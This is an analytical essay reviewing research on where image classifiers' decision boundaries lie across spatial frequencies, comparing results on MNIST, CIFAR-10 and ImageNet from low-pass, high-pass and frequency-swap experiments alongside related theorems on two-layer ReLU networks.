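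Ring shares of the squared gradient can be flat, or even rise gently to a peak in the middle, while margins rise steadily from the lowest frequency, because outer rings contain more waves. The ring at 5 cycles has about 31 waves, and the ring at 56 cycles has about 350. If both rings had the same share of the total, each wave on the outer ring would have about an eleventh of the squared gradient of a wave on the inner ring, so its gradient would be about 3.3 times smaller. DCT blocks all contain the same number of components, so by the linear formula the margin would be about 3.3 times as large in a block at the higher frequency.

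A proper comparison of the two measures would divide each share by the number of waves on its ring. This would also correct for the rings beyond 112 cycles, which run off the edges of the square and contain fewer and fewer waves. Some of the tapering at the highest frequencies comes from this geometry alone. The measures would still differ because a gradient is the slope at the image itself, which predicts the distance to the boundary only if the scores stay roughly linear between the image and the boundary.

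Krishnamachari and colleagues connect their mid-frequency peak with an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, which they say showed that low-frequency changes cannot easily fool standard ImageNet networks. That summary is too strong, because Sharma and colleagues found low-frequency changes less effective than unrestricted ones against NASNet, but more effective than changes restricted to middle or high frequencies.

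### Could DeepFool or the DCT have produced the pattern?

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues questioned DeepFool and asked whether another attack would give the same results. The comparison with plain gradient descent used a LeNet on MNIST, so support for the ImageNet margins has to come from other evidence.

DeepFool can find nearby boundaries at high frequencies when they exist. It did so for the ResNet-18 trained on high-pass digits and for an ImageNet network trained on photographs with their low and high frequencies swapped. These results rule out a failure tied to high frequencies as such, but not the reviewer's concern that DeepFool overestimates distances in uninformative directions, because swapping the frequencies also moves those directions.

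The experiment by Sharma and colleagues is more helpful here because it used a different algorithm, which carries momentum from one gradient step to the next, and high-frequency changes still did worse than low-frequency ones. Both algorithms follow gradients, though, so misleading gradients at high frequencies could have made both perform poorly there. A gradient-free search inside the same DCT blocks would be a stronger test. The reviewer raised the paper's rating after the reply but kept "some remaining concerns around the confounding factors", which seems fair for ImageNet.

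Two other reviewers questioned the DCT. One regretted that all the results on real images depended on it, and the other said the paper gave no reason for choosing it. A badly chosen basis can hide a pattern, as a random one does, but it can't create one, because the margin in a frequency band doesn't depend on which other directions are measured. Using the DCT does leave open whether spatial frequency itself matters or merely correlates with some other property of the learned features.

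There is a mathematical reason to expect frequency to matter in convolutional networks. Tsuzuku and Sato considered a stack of convolutional layers with no nonlinear steps, filters that move one pixel at a time, and images whose opposite edges join up. They proved that at least one of the inputs of a given length that produce the largest response is a single Fourier wave, with some mixture of colours. If the filters move in larger steps, the most effective input is a combination of a few waves. Real networks are nonlinear, so the proof is only suggestive, but it makes a frequency basis a much less arbitrary choice.

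The random-basis control covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10, perhaps because a random basis for one colour channel of a 224×224-pixel image would have about 2.5 billion entries. Modas restates the ImageNet result in his thesis, but he co-authored the original paper, so this is not an independent replication. Other groups' maps and gradients support parts of the pattern, but they measure different quantities.

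### Information in the fine detail of photographs

As on MNIST, the frequencies with large margins still carry information about the class. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered photographs. Some high-pass images were so faint that the researchers had to rescale them to make anything visible, yet networks classified more than 50% of them correctly. Networks also classified more than 30% of images correctly when low-pass filtering reduced them to blobs of colour. Random guessing would give 0.1%. These scores depend on each filter's cutoff frequency, so they don't show which end of the spectrum is more informative.

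A milder filter gives a better idea of how much information the low frequencies contain. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with nothing above 22 cycles per image in either direction, which leaves 4% of the waves. It reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the standard network. Low-pass training did not reduce accuracy on MNIST, but the 5.4-point loss on ImageNet suggests that the higher frequencies there contain some useful information that the low ones lack.

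Standard networks use some of this information. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet classes and removed high frequencies from the test images only. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 77.2% without the frequencies above 37 cycles, and to 54.2% without those above 20. These drops are consistent with large margins at high frequencies, because removing a whole range of frequencies changes an image a lot. If energy falls with the square of frequency, about a quarter of a photograph's energy, excluding its average brightness, lies above 37 cycles.

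Standard training may also leave some useful detail unused. In a further experiment on the 25 classes, Krishnamachari and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed the network's sensitivity towards chosen frequencies. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 84.4% when the penalty favoured low frequencies, 86.2% for middle ones, 87.3% for high ones, and 88.5% when it pushed the network to spread its sensitivity across the spectrum. Gains on only 25 classes may not carry over to the full dataset, but if the network had already been using everything useful in the high frequencies, pushing it towards them should have helped little.

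## CIFAR-10: near boundaries at every frequency, and what happens when a band is removed

The exception is CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles in colour photographs 32 pixels wide. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained three networks on it: VGG-19 (89.39% test accuracy), ResNet-18 (90.05%) and DenseNet-121 (93.03%). They measured margins in 13 diagonal windows, the first covering 0 to 3.5 cycles per image and the last 12 to 15.5. For all three networks, the median margin was roughly even across the spectrum, with no steep climb towards the high frequencies. Training and test images again gave similar results, as did a grid of 49 blocks, 42 of them off the diagonal.

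Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues take the even curve as a sign that these networks use discriminative features at all frequencies. The curve alone can't establish this, because a flat DCT curve can also come from patterns that mix low and high frequencies. Testing whether the networks depend on fine detail requires removing it.

### Standard networks on low-pass images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept the lowest 16 × 16 of the 1,024 DCT components in each colour channel, a quarter of the total. The cutoff is 8 cycles per image. They tested the standard networks on these low-pass images and also trained networks from scratch on them.

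| Training images | Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on low-pass images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.4% |
| Ordinary | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% |
| Ordinary | DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% |
| Low-pass | VGG-19 | 85.16% | 84.81% |
| Low-pass | ResNet-18 | 85.47% | 84.77% |
| Low-pass | DenseNet-121 | 89.67% | 88.51% |

The standard DenseNet-121 misclassifies almost three quarters of the low-pass images. If energy falls with the square of frequency, the filter removes only about 15% of the original image's energy, excluding the average brightness. The filtered images also keep enough information to identify the class, since a DenseNet-121 trained on such images classifies 88.51% of them correctly. So the standard networks respond to frequencies above the cut, though they may be responding to patterns that combine low and high frequencies, such as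 sharp edges, which lose their shape when the high frequencies are removed.

The loss in accuracy varies a lot, from 28 percentage points for VGG-19 to 66 for DenseNet-121, although the three margin curves are similar. The same happened on MNIST, where LeNet and ResNet-18 had similar curves but very different accuracy on high-pass digits. DenseNet-121 is also the most accurate of the three CIFAR-10 networks, but three networks are too few to show whether more accurate networks lose more under the filter.

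A network trained without the high frequencies loses little accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues put the loss on ordinary images at around 3%, which is right for DenseNet-121 (3.4 points) but a little low for VGG-19 (4.2) and ResNet-18 (4.6). Most of what the high frequencies contribute on CIFAR-10 is therefore redundant, as it is on MNIST. But the boundaries at these frequencies are near in the CIFAR-10 networks and very distant in the MNIST networks, so redundancy alone doesn't determine where the boundaries go.

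### Gradients, attacks and missing components

Maiya and colleagues found the same contrast between datasets with a different measure. They compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-pixel-wide images. They attacked standard networks, computed how fast the highest class score changed with each pixel of the attack's perturbation, and took the DCT of this gradient. Averaged over the validation images, the gradients were largest towards the higher frequencies on CIFAR-10, but in the low to middle range on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The contrast also appeared with ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and with attacks limited by Euclidean length.

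They divide an image into 8 × 8-pixel blocks, as JPEG compression does, and measure frequency within each block rather than across the whole image. They number the 64 DCT patterns of a block from 0 (its average) to 63 (the finest checkerboard). Frequency is therefore measured per pixel, so a pattern with half a cycle across a block corresponds to 2 cycles per image on CIFAR-10, 4 on TinyImageNet and 14 on ImageNet.

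When Maiya and colleagues restricted an attack to one of these frequencies at a time, higher frequencies worked better against standard CIFAR-10 networks, whereas Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found an even spread. The sign step in Maiya and colleagues' attacks may explain part of this difference, since it shifts some low-frequency content to higher frequencies. It can't explain all of it, because the gradients for attacks limited by Euclidean length showed the same pattern.

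*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) describes a search for images that produce nearly the same internal features in a network as a given CIFAR-10 test image. For a regular network, the resulting images differed from their starting points mainly at middle frequencies. The results of the three methods thus differ on where in the spectrum a CIFAR-10 network is most sensitive, and none shows the strong concentration at low frequencies seen in the margins for MNIST and ImageNet.

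*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) supports the difference between datasets. It compares the Fourier spectra of unrestricted adversarial changes and reports that a standard ImageNet network relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The ImageNet network was a vision transformer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset.

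*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) compares accuracy on natural and attacked images after low-pass filtering. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the gap grew as the filter let through higher frequencies. I would not put much weight on this as evidence about frequency. Standard networks do badly on heavily filtered images even without an attack, so the gap can't be large until the filter is fairly mild.

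Maiya and colleagues also removed frequencies from the training images. They split the 64 block frequencies into four equal bands, and in each run set a random share of one band's components to zero. They trained a network for each combination of four bands and nine shares, 36 per dataset, and tested them on ordinary images. With 90% of the lowest band dropped, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping much of the highest band made little or no difference on the two larger datasets.

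The order of the three datasets is what one would expect if CIFAR-10 networks can use higher frequencies instead, but the size of the differences is partly due to the blocks. The lowest band reaches up to roughly a quarter of a cycle per pixel, which is 8 cycles per image on CIFAR-10 and 56 on ImageNet. Its first component is the average of each block. These averages form a thumbnail of 4 × 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 28 × 28 on ImageNet, where a person could often still recognise the subject. Dropping the band therefore removes far more recognisable content from an ImageNet photograph. The dropping was also random. If each training image had its own draw, every component was still present about a tenth of the time, so the 2% decline on CIFAR-10 is the effect of making low frequencies rare in training rather than removing them entirely.

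### How much of this is image size?

The simplest explanation for the CIFAR-10 result is that its images contain only frequencies that count as low on ImageNet. Their spectrum ends at 16 cycles per image, a range covered by the first two of the 14 ImageNet blocks. On this view, the CIFAR-10 curve corresponds to the low-frequency end of the ImageNet curve, where the boundaries are also near. Shrinking a photograph to 32 pixels removes the higher frequencies, to which ImageNet networks respond weakly.

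MNIST is evidence against this explanation, because its images are even smaller than those of CIFAR-10, yet its margins rise steeply with frequency. However, MNIST contains digits rather than photographs, so the two datasets differ in more than image size.

SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, is a better control because its images, like those of CIFAR-10, are in colour and 32 pixels wide. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) compared standard networks on the two datasets. As they filtered the test images more strongly, the CIFAR-10 network stayed more accurate without low frequencies than without high ones, while the opposite was true of the SVHN network. They also made Fourier heat maps from 1,000 correctly classified test images per dataset, with noise of length 4 in each colour channel.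 The CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low- and high-frequency noise, and the SVHN network only to low-frequency noise.

So two datasets with the same number of pixels can produce quite different sensitivities. Architecture is unlikely to account for the difference. Bernhard and colleagues used a VGG-like network for SVHN and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, but VGG-19 also has even margins on CIFAR-10.

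Maiya and colleagues tested the effect of size in the other direction by shrinking the ImageNet and TinyImageNet photographs, training new networks on them, and computing the gradients again. They report that the pattern did not change and conclude that it depends on the dataset, not merely on the size of its images. This is the most direct evidence against the size explanation, but it concerns gradients at block frequencies rather than margins. The missing experiment is to shrink ImageNet to 32 pixels and measure the margin in each band. Similar margins across the bands would mean that size matters a good deal.

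Image size affects how small an adversarial change can be. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses datasets built to isolate resolution. On one of them, the mean squared change per pixel needed to alter the answer fell by a factor of 15 as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. But an image at the higher resolution has 39 times as many pixels, so by my arithmetic the Euclidean length of the change grew by a factor of about 1.6. Both figures measure the overall distance to the boundary, not how that distance varies with frequency.

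Another possibility is that low frequencies are not quite enough to separate the CIFAR-10 classes. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) makes a general argument of this kind. If most of the variation in the data lies along a few directions and the classes overlap there, a good classifier has to use the remaining directions, where the data vary little. Gradient descent learns those directions slowly, so when training stops the boundary is still closer to the data than it needs to be.

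Applied to frequency, the argument fits two of the three datasets. Low-pass training doesn't reduce accuracy on MNIST, where high-frequency margins are large, but reduces it by 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-10, where they are small. The argument fits ImageNet less well, because margins there rise with frequency, yet low-pass training lowered accuracy by 5.4 points in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, which used a stronger filter. I suspect image size and subject matter both contribute. A shrunken photograph keeps only fairly coarse frequencies, and telling a cat from a dog at that size takes most of them, while reading a house number takes only the coarsest.

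Bernhard and colleagues also asked whether one could make networks more robust by tying them to low frequencies. They added a penalty to the training loss,

λ · ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖²,

where f(x) is the list of class scores for an image, x_low is its low-pass version and λ sets the strength. The penalty is small when the network gives both versions similar scores. They then attacked the networks, allowing a change of at most 0.03 per pixel. On SVHN, the best network still classified 41% of the attacked images correctly, with a filter that kept frequencies up to 6 cycles per image. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 0% for every filter they tried.

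Removing high frequencies from the training images as well raised the score on CIFAR-10 to at most 11%, which suggests that near boundaries at high frequencies were only a small part of the obstacle. An ImageNet subset with ten broad classes also scored 0%, although one might have expected it to behave more like SVHN if ImageNet networks depend mainly on low frequencies. A network can have its nearest boundaries at low frequencies and still gain nothing from this penalty.

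### Erasing boundaries and bringing them back

Low-pass training changes one dataset in one known way, so it gives better evidence about cause and effect than the earlier comparisons between datasets that differ in many ways. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the margins of the DenseNet-121 trained from scratch on low-pass CIFAR-10. Its median margin was now large in the removed band. In the highest-frequency window, 95% of the test images had a margin above 5.05. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image, would shift every value by about 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1.

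They got the same result from a network that already had boundaries at high frequencies. They trained the standard DenseNet-121 for a few more epochs (passes through the training images) on low-pass images only, with a small learning rate, and it became invariant to the removed band. It still classified 90.79% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 93.03% before this extra training and 89.67% for the network trained from scratch.

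As with high-pass MNIST, restoring a band that was missing in training hurts accuracy far less than removing one that the network uses. In the table above, every network trained on low-pass images scores 0.35 to 1.16 points higher on ordinary images than on low-pass ones, so the invariance isn't perfect.

Bernhard and colleagues found something similar with their heat maps. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with different amounts of low-pass filtering, and the stronger the filter, the less sensitive the network was to high-frequency noise. This supports the finding with a different architecture and measure, although a single wave of fixed size can miss a near boundary.

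Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then tried to erase boundaries and restore them. They made two filtered copies of CIFAR-10. The low-pass copy kept only the lowest 16 × 16 DCT components, and the high-pass copy kept only the highest 16 × 16. This high-pass filter is stricter than the one they used for MNIST, which removed only the lowest-frequency components. They trained one DenseNet-121 in three stages and tested it on both copies after each stage.

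| Stage | Training images | Accuracy on low-pass images | Accuracy on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | Both copies | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| Forgetting, 30 epochs | Low-pass only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
| Recovery, 30 epochs | Both copies | 86.1% | 59.11% |

The first row shows that the finest detail in these tiny photographs carries a good deal of information about the class. With only frequencies of at least 8 cycles per image in both directions, the network classifies more than half of the images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

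After the second stage, the network's accuracy on those images fell to chance. At high frequencies, the margins of 1,000 low-pass test images were small after the first stage, very large after the second, and small again after the third. The very large margins indicate that the boundaries had disappeared after the second stage, whereas the drop in accuracy alone could have meant that they had moved to the wrong places.

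Neural networks often forget an earlier task when trained on a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. One usual explanation is that the new task needs the same weights. Here, though, accuracy on the low-pass images rose by only 1.2 points after the high-frequency boundaries disappeared, so those boundaries had been doing it almost no harm. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a boundary lasts only as long as the training data contain the features that hold it in place.

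The recovery is less informative than the forgetting. The network trained on both copies for 30 epochs, more than half of the usual 50-epoch run on CIFAR-10, and a fresh network might have reached 59% in the same time. The result shows that the network could still learn the high-frequency features, but not whether it had kept any trace of them.

### A theorem that points the other way

Low-pass images have no content in the removed band, so training on them does not penalise the network for responding to that band. This leaves unexplained why the boundaries move out of it. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proved that they do not move out in a simple kind of network, which stays sensitive to directions in which its training data have no content.

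Their network has d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons:

N(x) = Σ u_i · max(0, w_i·x), summed over i = 1, …, m.

The sign of N(x) gives the class. Each neuron computes a weighted sum w_i·x and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The initial weights w_i are random, with variance 1/d per entry. The output weights u_i are fixed at ±1/√m, and gradient descent trains only the w_i.

Suppose all the training data lie in a subspace P, which leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused. In low-pass CIFAR-10, for example, d = 3,072 and ℓ = 2,304. Each training step changes w_i by a weighted sum of training images. These images all lie in P, so their sum does too, and the part of w_i outside P keeps its random starting value.

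These leftover weights don't affect the output on any training image, but they do affect it as soon as an input steps outside P. For a point in P at which k of the m neurons are active (that is, have w_i·x ≥ 0), Melamed and colleagues show that the part of the gradient outside P has a length of at least

√( kℓ / 2md )

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For low-pass CIFAR-10 with half of the neurons active, the bound is √(0.5 × 0.75 / 2) ≈ 0.43. An image with a score of 5 would then have a boundary at most about 12 away, if the score kept falling at that rate. If the input values have a typical size of 1, the image itself has a length of about 55.

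A large gradient doesn't prove that a boundary is near, because the score could level off before the answer changes. Melamed and colleagues prove in a second theorem that a small change outside P does alter the answer, and that a single direction works for every point in P. This theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which low-pass CIFAR-10 satisfies only if the network has at most seven hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof, and the gradient bound doesn't depend on it.

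They also show two ways to avoid the problem. One is to start with smaller weights. If the initial standard deviation is 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the gradient outside P has a length of at most 1/√d, which is about 0.02 for CIFAR-10. The other is L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, often called weight decay. It pulls every weight towards zero at every step. Weights inside P can resist because the data keep pushing them back, but those outside P have nothing to oppose the pull. After T steps with learning rate η and penalty λ, they have shrunk by the factor

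(1 − ηλ)^T.

Their experiments go a little beyond the theorem. They projected MNIST onto the 32 directions in which it varies most and trained a three-layer network on the result. Dividing the first layer's initial weights by a constant moved the boundary farther from the data in directions outside the data subspace, but had almost no effect in directions inside it. In a five-layer network trained on seven points along a line, the boundary ran close to the line under standard training, but crossed it almost at a right angle when the network had smaller initial weights or was regularised.

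Real images don't lie exactly in a subspace, although 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that the directions in which the training data vary most contribute very little to adversarial changes, and that directions ranked in the middle by variance contribute the most individually. This is broadly what one would expect if classifiers are poorly protected against changes in directions with little variation, or if those directions carry useful information, as CIFAR-10's high frequencies do.

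### Does weight decay reconcile the two results?

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained all their CIFAR-10 networks with a weight decay of 0.0005, so they did use the second remedy. Whether it was strong enough depends on the number of training steps, the learning rate and the momentum. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each epoch took 391 steps with batches of 128. The learning rate rose to 0.21 and fell again over 50 epochs, so its average was about half the peak. The momentum of 0.9 carried nine tenths of each step's movement over into the next, which makes a small, steady pull such as weight decay about ten times as effective.

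| Run | Steps | Average learning rate | Factor without momentum | Factor with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch, 50 epochs | 19,550 | 0.105 | 0.36 | 0.00003 |
| Forgetting stage, 30 epochs | 11,730 | 0.025 | 0.86 | 0.23 |

Melamed and colleagues' analysis requires a factor of at most 1/√(2d), or about 0.013, to reduce the gradient as much as small initial weights do. Training from scratch easily meets this target if we include momentum, but misses it by a wide margin if we don't. So the theorem and the experiment need not conflict for the network trained from scratch on low-pass images, because weight decay had ample time to remove whatever the random starting weights contributed in the empty band.

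The forgetting stage is harder to explain in this way. If it used the same weight decay and momentum, the weights in the empty band would have shrunk by a factor of about four. In a linear classifier, this would make the margin in that band about four times as large, which seems too little for boundaries that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe as "completely *erased*". The fine-tuned network is similarly hard to explain, because it was trained for only a few epochs at a small learning rate. Modest shrinkage in each layer of a deep network could compound, but the same weights also process the low frequencies that the network still needs.

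This sharing is probably the main reason the theorem doesn't carry over directly. The theorem assumes a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, so a weight vector can be split into a part inside P and a part outside. A convolutional network applies the same small filter, typically 3 × 3 pixels, all over the image. Three neighbouring pixels in a smooth image can still form any pattern of three values, including a faint bright-dark-bright one, so training on low-pass images can change every weight in the filter. Those changes also alter the response to high frequencies, because no part of the filter is specific to the removed band.

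That explains how the response to an absent band can change during training, but not why it should shrink. If anything, the overlap between neighbouring frequencies that Tsuzuku and Sato found in small filters should keep the response from shrinking just above the cut. Melamed and colleagues name convolutional networks as a direction for future work. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) notes another restriction, describing their network as "lazy-trained", meaning that its weights stay close to where they started.

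The theorem shows another ambiguity in the claim that networks become invariant to non-discriminative directions, because there are two kinds of such direction. Along the first kind, the data vary in ways unrelated to the class, as in the 99 noise directions of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' artificial data. A network that responds to these directions makes mistakes in training, so the data push it towards invariance, and the network trained on those data became roughly invariant without explicit regularisation. Along the second kind, the data don't vary at all, as in the removed band of low-pass CIFAR-10. Responding to such a direction causes no mistakes in training, so any invariance has to come from the architecture, the initial weights or the training method.

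Modas acknowledges the architecture and the training algorithm as possible alternative explanations, and regards the filtering experiments, along with others that swap the frequencies, as designed to rule them out. The filtering experiments do show that the data matter, since the same network and training method give near boundaries with one set of images and distant ones with the other. But because the training method was kept constant, they can't show that a different one would give the same result. Training the DenseNet-121 on low-pass CIFAR-10 again with the weight decay set to zero would test this. If the margins in the empty band stayed large, convolution or some other property of deep networks would be responsible. If they became small, that would mean weight decay removes the boundaries there, and the missing features only make this possible.

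## Data or network: swapped frequencies and artificial images

Low-pass training on CIFAR-10 shows that changing the training images can change the margins, but not why standard networks on MNIST and ImageNet have their nearest boundaries at low frequencies. The cause may be the training images, whose classes differ most at low frequencies. It may be the architecture, if convolutional networks respond more strongly to some frequencies whatever images they learn from. Or it may be gradient descent, if it learns some frequencies before others and makes little further progress once the network classifies the training images correctly. To separate these causes, researchers have moved the content of real images to other frequencies and built artificial images in which every frequency is equally useful for classification.

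### Swapping low and high frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made flipped versions of all three datasets. They computed each image's table of DCT coefficients, reversed the order of its rows and columns, and transformed the result back into pixels. The coefficient at position (i, j) moves to (N − 1 − i, N − 1 − j), so the coefficient for average brightness swaps with the one for the finest checkerboard. The swap loses no information, since doing it twice restores the image. It also preserves the distance between any two images, because it only rearranges coefficients.

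The effect on the pixels follows from the formula for the DCT patterns. Along a single row, and apart from a constant, pattern k turns into

cos( (2n + 1)(N − 1 − k)π / 2N ) = (−1)^n · sin( (2n + 1)(k + 1)π / 2N ).

Swapping the frequencies turns each wave into a wave of almost the original frequency, with the sign of every other pixel reversed. Uniform grey becomes a one-pixel checkerboard that fades towards the edges, and broad shapes become gradual changes in the checkerboard's strength.

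Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then trained networks from scratch on the flipped images. The table compares networks trained on ordinary images with networks trained on flipped ones, each tested on the kind of image it was trained on.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.35% | 99.34% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99.53% | 99.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 89.39% | 87.42% |
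| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 91.19% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 68.12% |

After the swap, each network misclassifies one more of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. The eight-point drop in accuracy on ImageNet is harder to interpret, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stopped training at epoch 68 of a planned 90 to save computation. They also used standard training settings without tuning them for flipped images, so a ResNet-50 could probably exceed 68.12%.

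Networks trained on ordinary images and networks trained on flipped ones learned quite different things. The ordinary networks classified at most 18.73% of flipped digits correctly, about 10% of flipped CIFAR-10 images and less than 0.3% of flipped ImageNet photographs. The networks trained on flipped images did no better on ordinary ones, and most of these scores are close to what guessing would give.

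On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins changed with the data. After the frequencies were flipped, the boundaries were near at high frequencies and distant at low ones. This held for both training and test images, and on the grid of blocks as well as the diagonal. The swap had no obvious effect on CIFAR-10, as expected given that its original curve was already roughly even. If the architecture alone had fixed the margins, the curves for MNIST and ImageNet would not have changed.

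### What the imperfect mirror leaves to the architecture

The flipped curves are not exact mirror images of the originals. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mention the mismatch but don't measure it. It matters because some networks would have to produce an exact mirror image.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every pixel to every neuron in its first layer, so its architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours. If its starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, rotating or reflecting the space of images leaves the distribution of those weights unchanged, and gradient descent on the transformed images produces the same network in transformed coordinates. The frequency swap is such a transformation, and it maps each window on the diagonal exactly onto another. An MLP's margin curve would therefore flip perfectly, apart from chance differences between training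 runs.

Convolutional networks depend on which pixels are neighbours, so if the training was the same, a mismatch larger than chance must come from their architecture. The training was the same on MNIST, with the same number of epochs and the same learning rate, but not on ImageNet, where the standard ResNet-50 came pretrained with settings that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not know. They also give no measure of how much a curve varies between runs, so nobody can yet say how much of the mismatch is due to chance.

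The swap may also be an easy test for a convolutional network. In an alternating pattern, every second pixel has the same sign, so a layer that moves two pixels at a time can turn the checkerboard back into a smooth pattern. Good accuracy on images with swapped frequencies therefore doesn't show that these networks would be equally accurate on any rearrangement of the input.

### The objection about causation

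One NeurIPS reviewer called the link from discriminative features to small margins "only tenuously substantiated" and thought the paper's artificial data was too simple to rule out some unknown cause in real images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues answer in the paper's discussion section that nobody knows the discriminative features of real images, so one can only establish their role by manipulating the data. Swapping the frequencies also swaps the margins when everything else is unchanged. From this they conclude that the margins are "necessarily caused by the information present in the data", and they cite low-pass training as further support.

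The reviewer found the doubts "reasonably alleviated" but advised separating cause from association more clearly in the wording. Another reviewer raised the paper's score on condition that the final version deal with all possible confounding factors.

Swapping the frequencies gives good evidence that the data help determine how distant the boundaries are, but it moves more than the information about the class. It also moves the energy of the images and the size of the differences between classes. On MNIST, the high frequencies are informative but have distant boundaries in a standard network, so information alone doesn't explain the distance. To find out which property matters, one would have to change the energy at each frequency while leaving the information where it is.

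### One informative direction among a hundred

With the artificial data of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, one knows the informative direction in advance. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and the form

x = U(x₁ ⊕ x₂), with x₁ = εy and x₂ drawn from N(0, σ²I₉₉).

The symbol ⊕ joins the informative number x₁ and the 99 noise numbers x₂ into one list. The random rotation U spreads the informative direction over all 100 coordinates. The experiment used ε = 5, σ = 1 and 10,000 training examples.

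They trained an MLP with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons, far larger than the task requires, and used no explicit regularisation. It classified every test example correctly. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the same kind of data. Each table entry gives the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of the margin over 1,000 examples.

| Directions | MLP | Logistic regression |
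|---|---|---|
| The informative one | 1.74 / 2.50 / 3.22 | 2.39 / 2.49 / 2.60 |
| All 99 noise directions | 4.85 / 12.36 / 31.60 | 36.7 / 38.3 / 39.92 |
| Three noise directions | 30.68 / 102.0 / 229.5 | 184.95 / 192.98 / 201.16 |

In the first row, both classifiers have a median margin of about 2.5, but if the classes lie at +5 and −5 along the informative direction, a boundary halfway between them is 5 away from each. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the margin as ε/2 and do not comment on the discrepancy. The simplest explanation is that ε was the distance between the two classes in the data they actually used, which puts the classes at ±2.5. This does not affect the comparison between directions.

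The MLP is far less sensitive to noise than to the informative direction, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues somewhat overstate this when they call it "approximately invariant". Its median margin across all 99 noise directions is only five times its margin along the informative one. The noise in a typical example has a length of about 10, so a well-chosen change in the noise directions only a quarter longer than that is enough to alter the answer. The figure of 102 is larger mainly because it was measured with changes allowed in just three directions.

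### Why a finite dataset prevents full invariance

Even a linear classifier can't become fully invariant to the noise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove this for a classifier that starts with zero weights and takes one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. Its weight vector is the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label:

w = Σ y·x, summed over the N examples.

Along the informative direction, every example contributes εy · y = ε, so the weight there is Nε. Along a noise direction, the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum is Gaussian with variance Nσ², so its typical size is σ√N.

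Let ξ be the margin along the informative direction divided by the margin in a subspace of S noise directions. By the margin formula for linear classifiers,

ξ² = ‖noise weights in the subspace‖² / (Nε)², which follows the distribution (σ² / Nε²) · χ²_S,

where χ²_S is the sum of the squares of S independent standard Gaussian numbers, about S on average. (The formal statement of the proposition gives Nσ²χ²_S instead. This contradicts both the proof and the median printed just below it, so it must be a misprint.) The noise margin is therefore larger than the informative margin by a factor of roughly

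1/ξ ≈ ε√N / (σ√S).

The factor grows as the square root of the number of examples, so doubling the factor takes four times as much data. It becomes infinite only with infinitely many examples.

With classes at ±2.5, the formula predicts a factor of 25 for all 99 noise directions. The logistic regression reached 15 and the MLP 5. Exact agreement would be surprising because both models trained for 500 epochs rather than one step, but the logistic regression's factor is at least of the right order of magnitude.

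The MLP's boundary must bend considerably, even though a flat one would have solved the task. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the MLP's finite noise margins, and the fluctuations in them, need not mean that its boundary is complicated, because a linear model would show similar effects. This explains the finite values but not the fluctuations. In a linear classifier the ratio between two margins is the same for every example, and in the table the logistic regression's ratio is 15.4 at all three percentiles. Its noise margins vary by only 9% between the 5th and 95th percentiles, while the MLP's vary by a factor of 6.5.

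### The same task, one frequency at a time

The same four researchers turned this design into a test of architectures. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, generated grey images of 32 × 32 pixels as

x = εyv + w,

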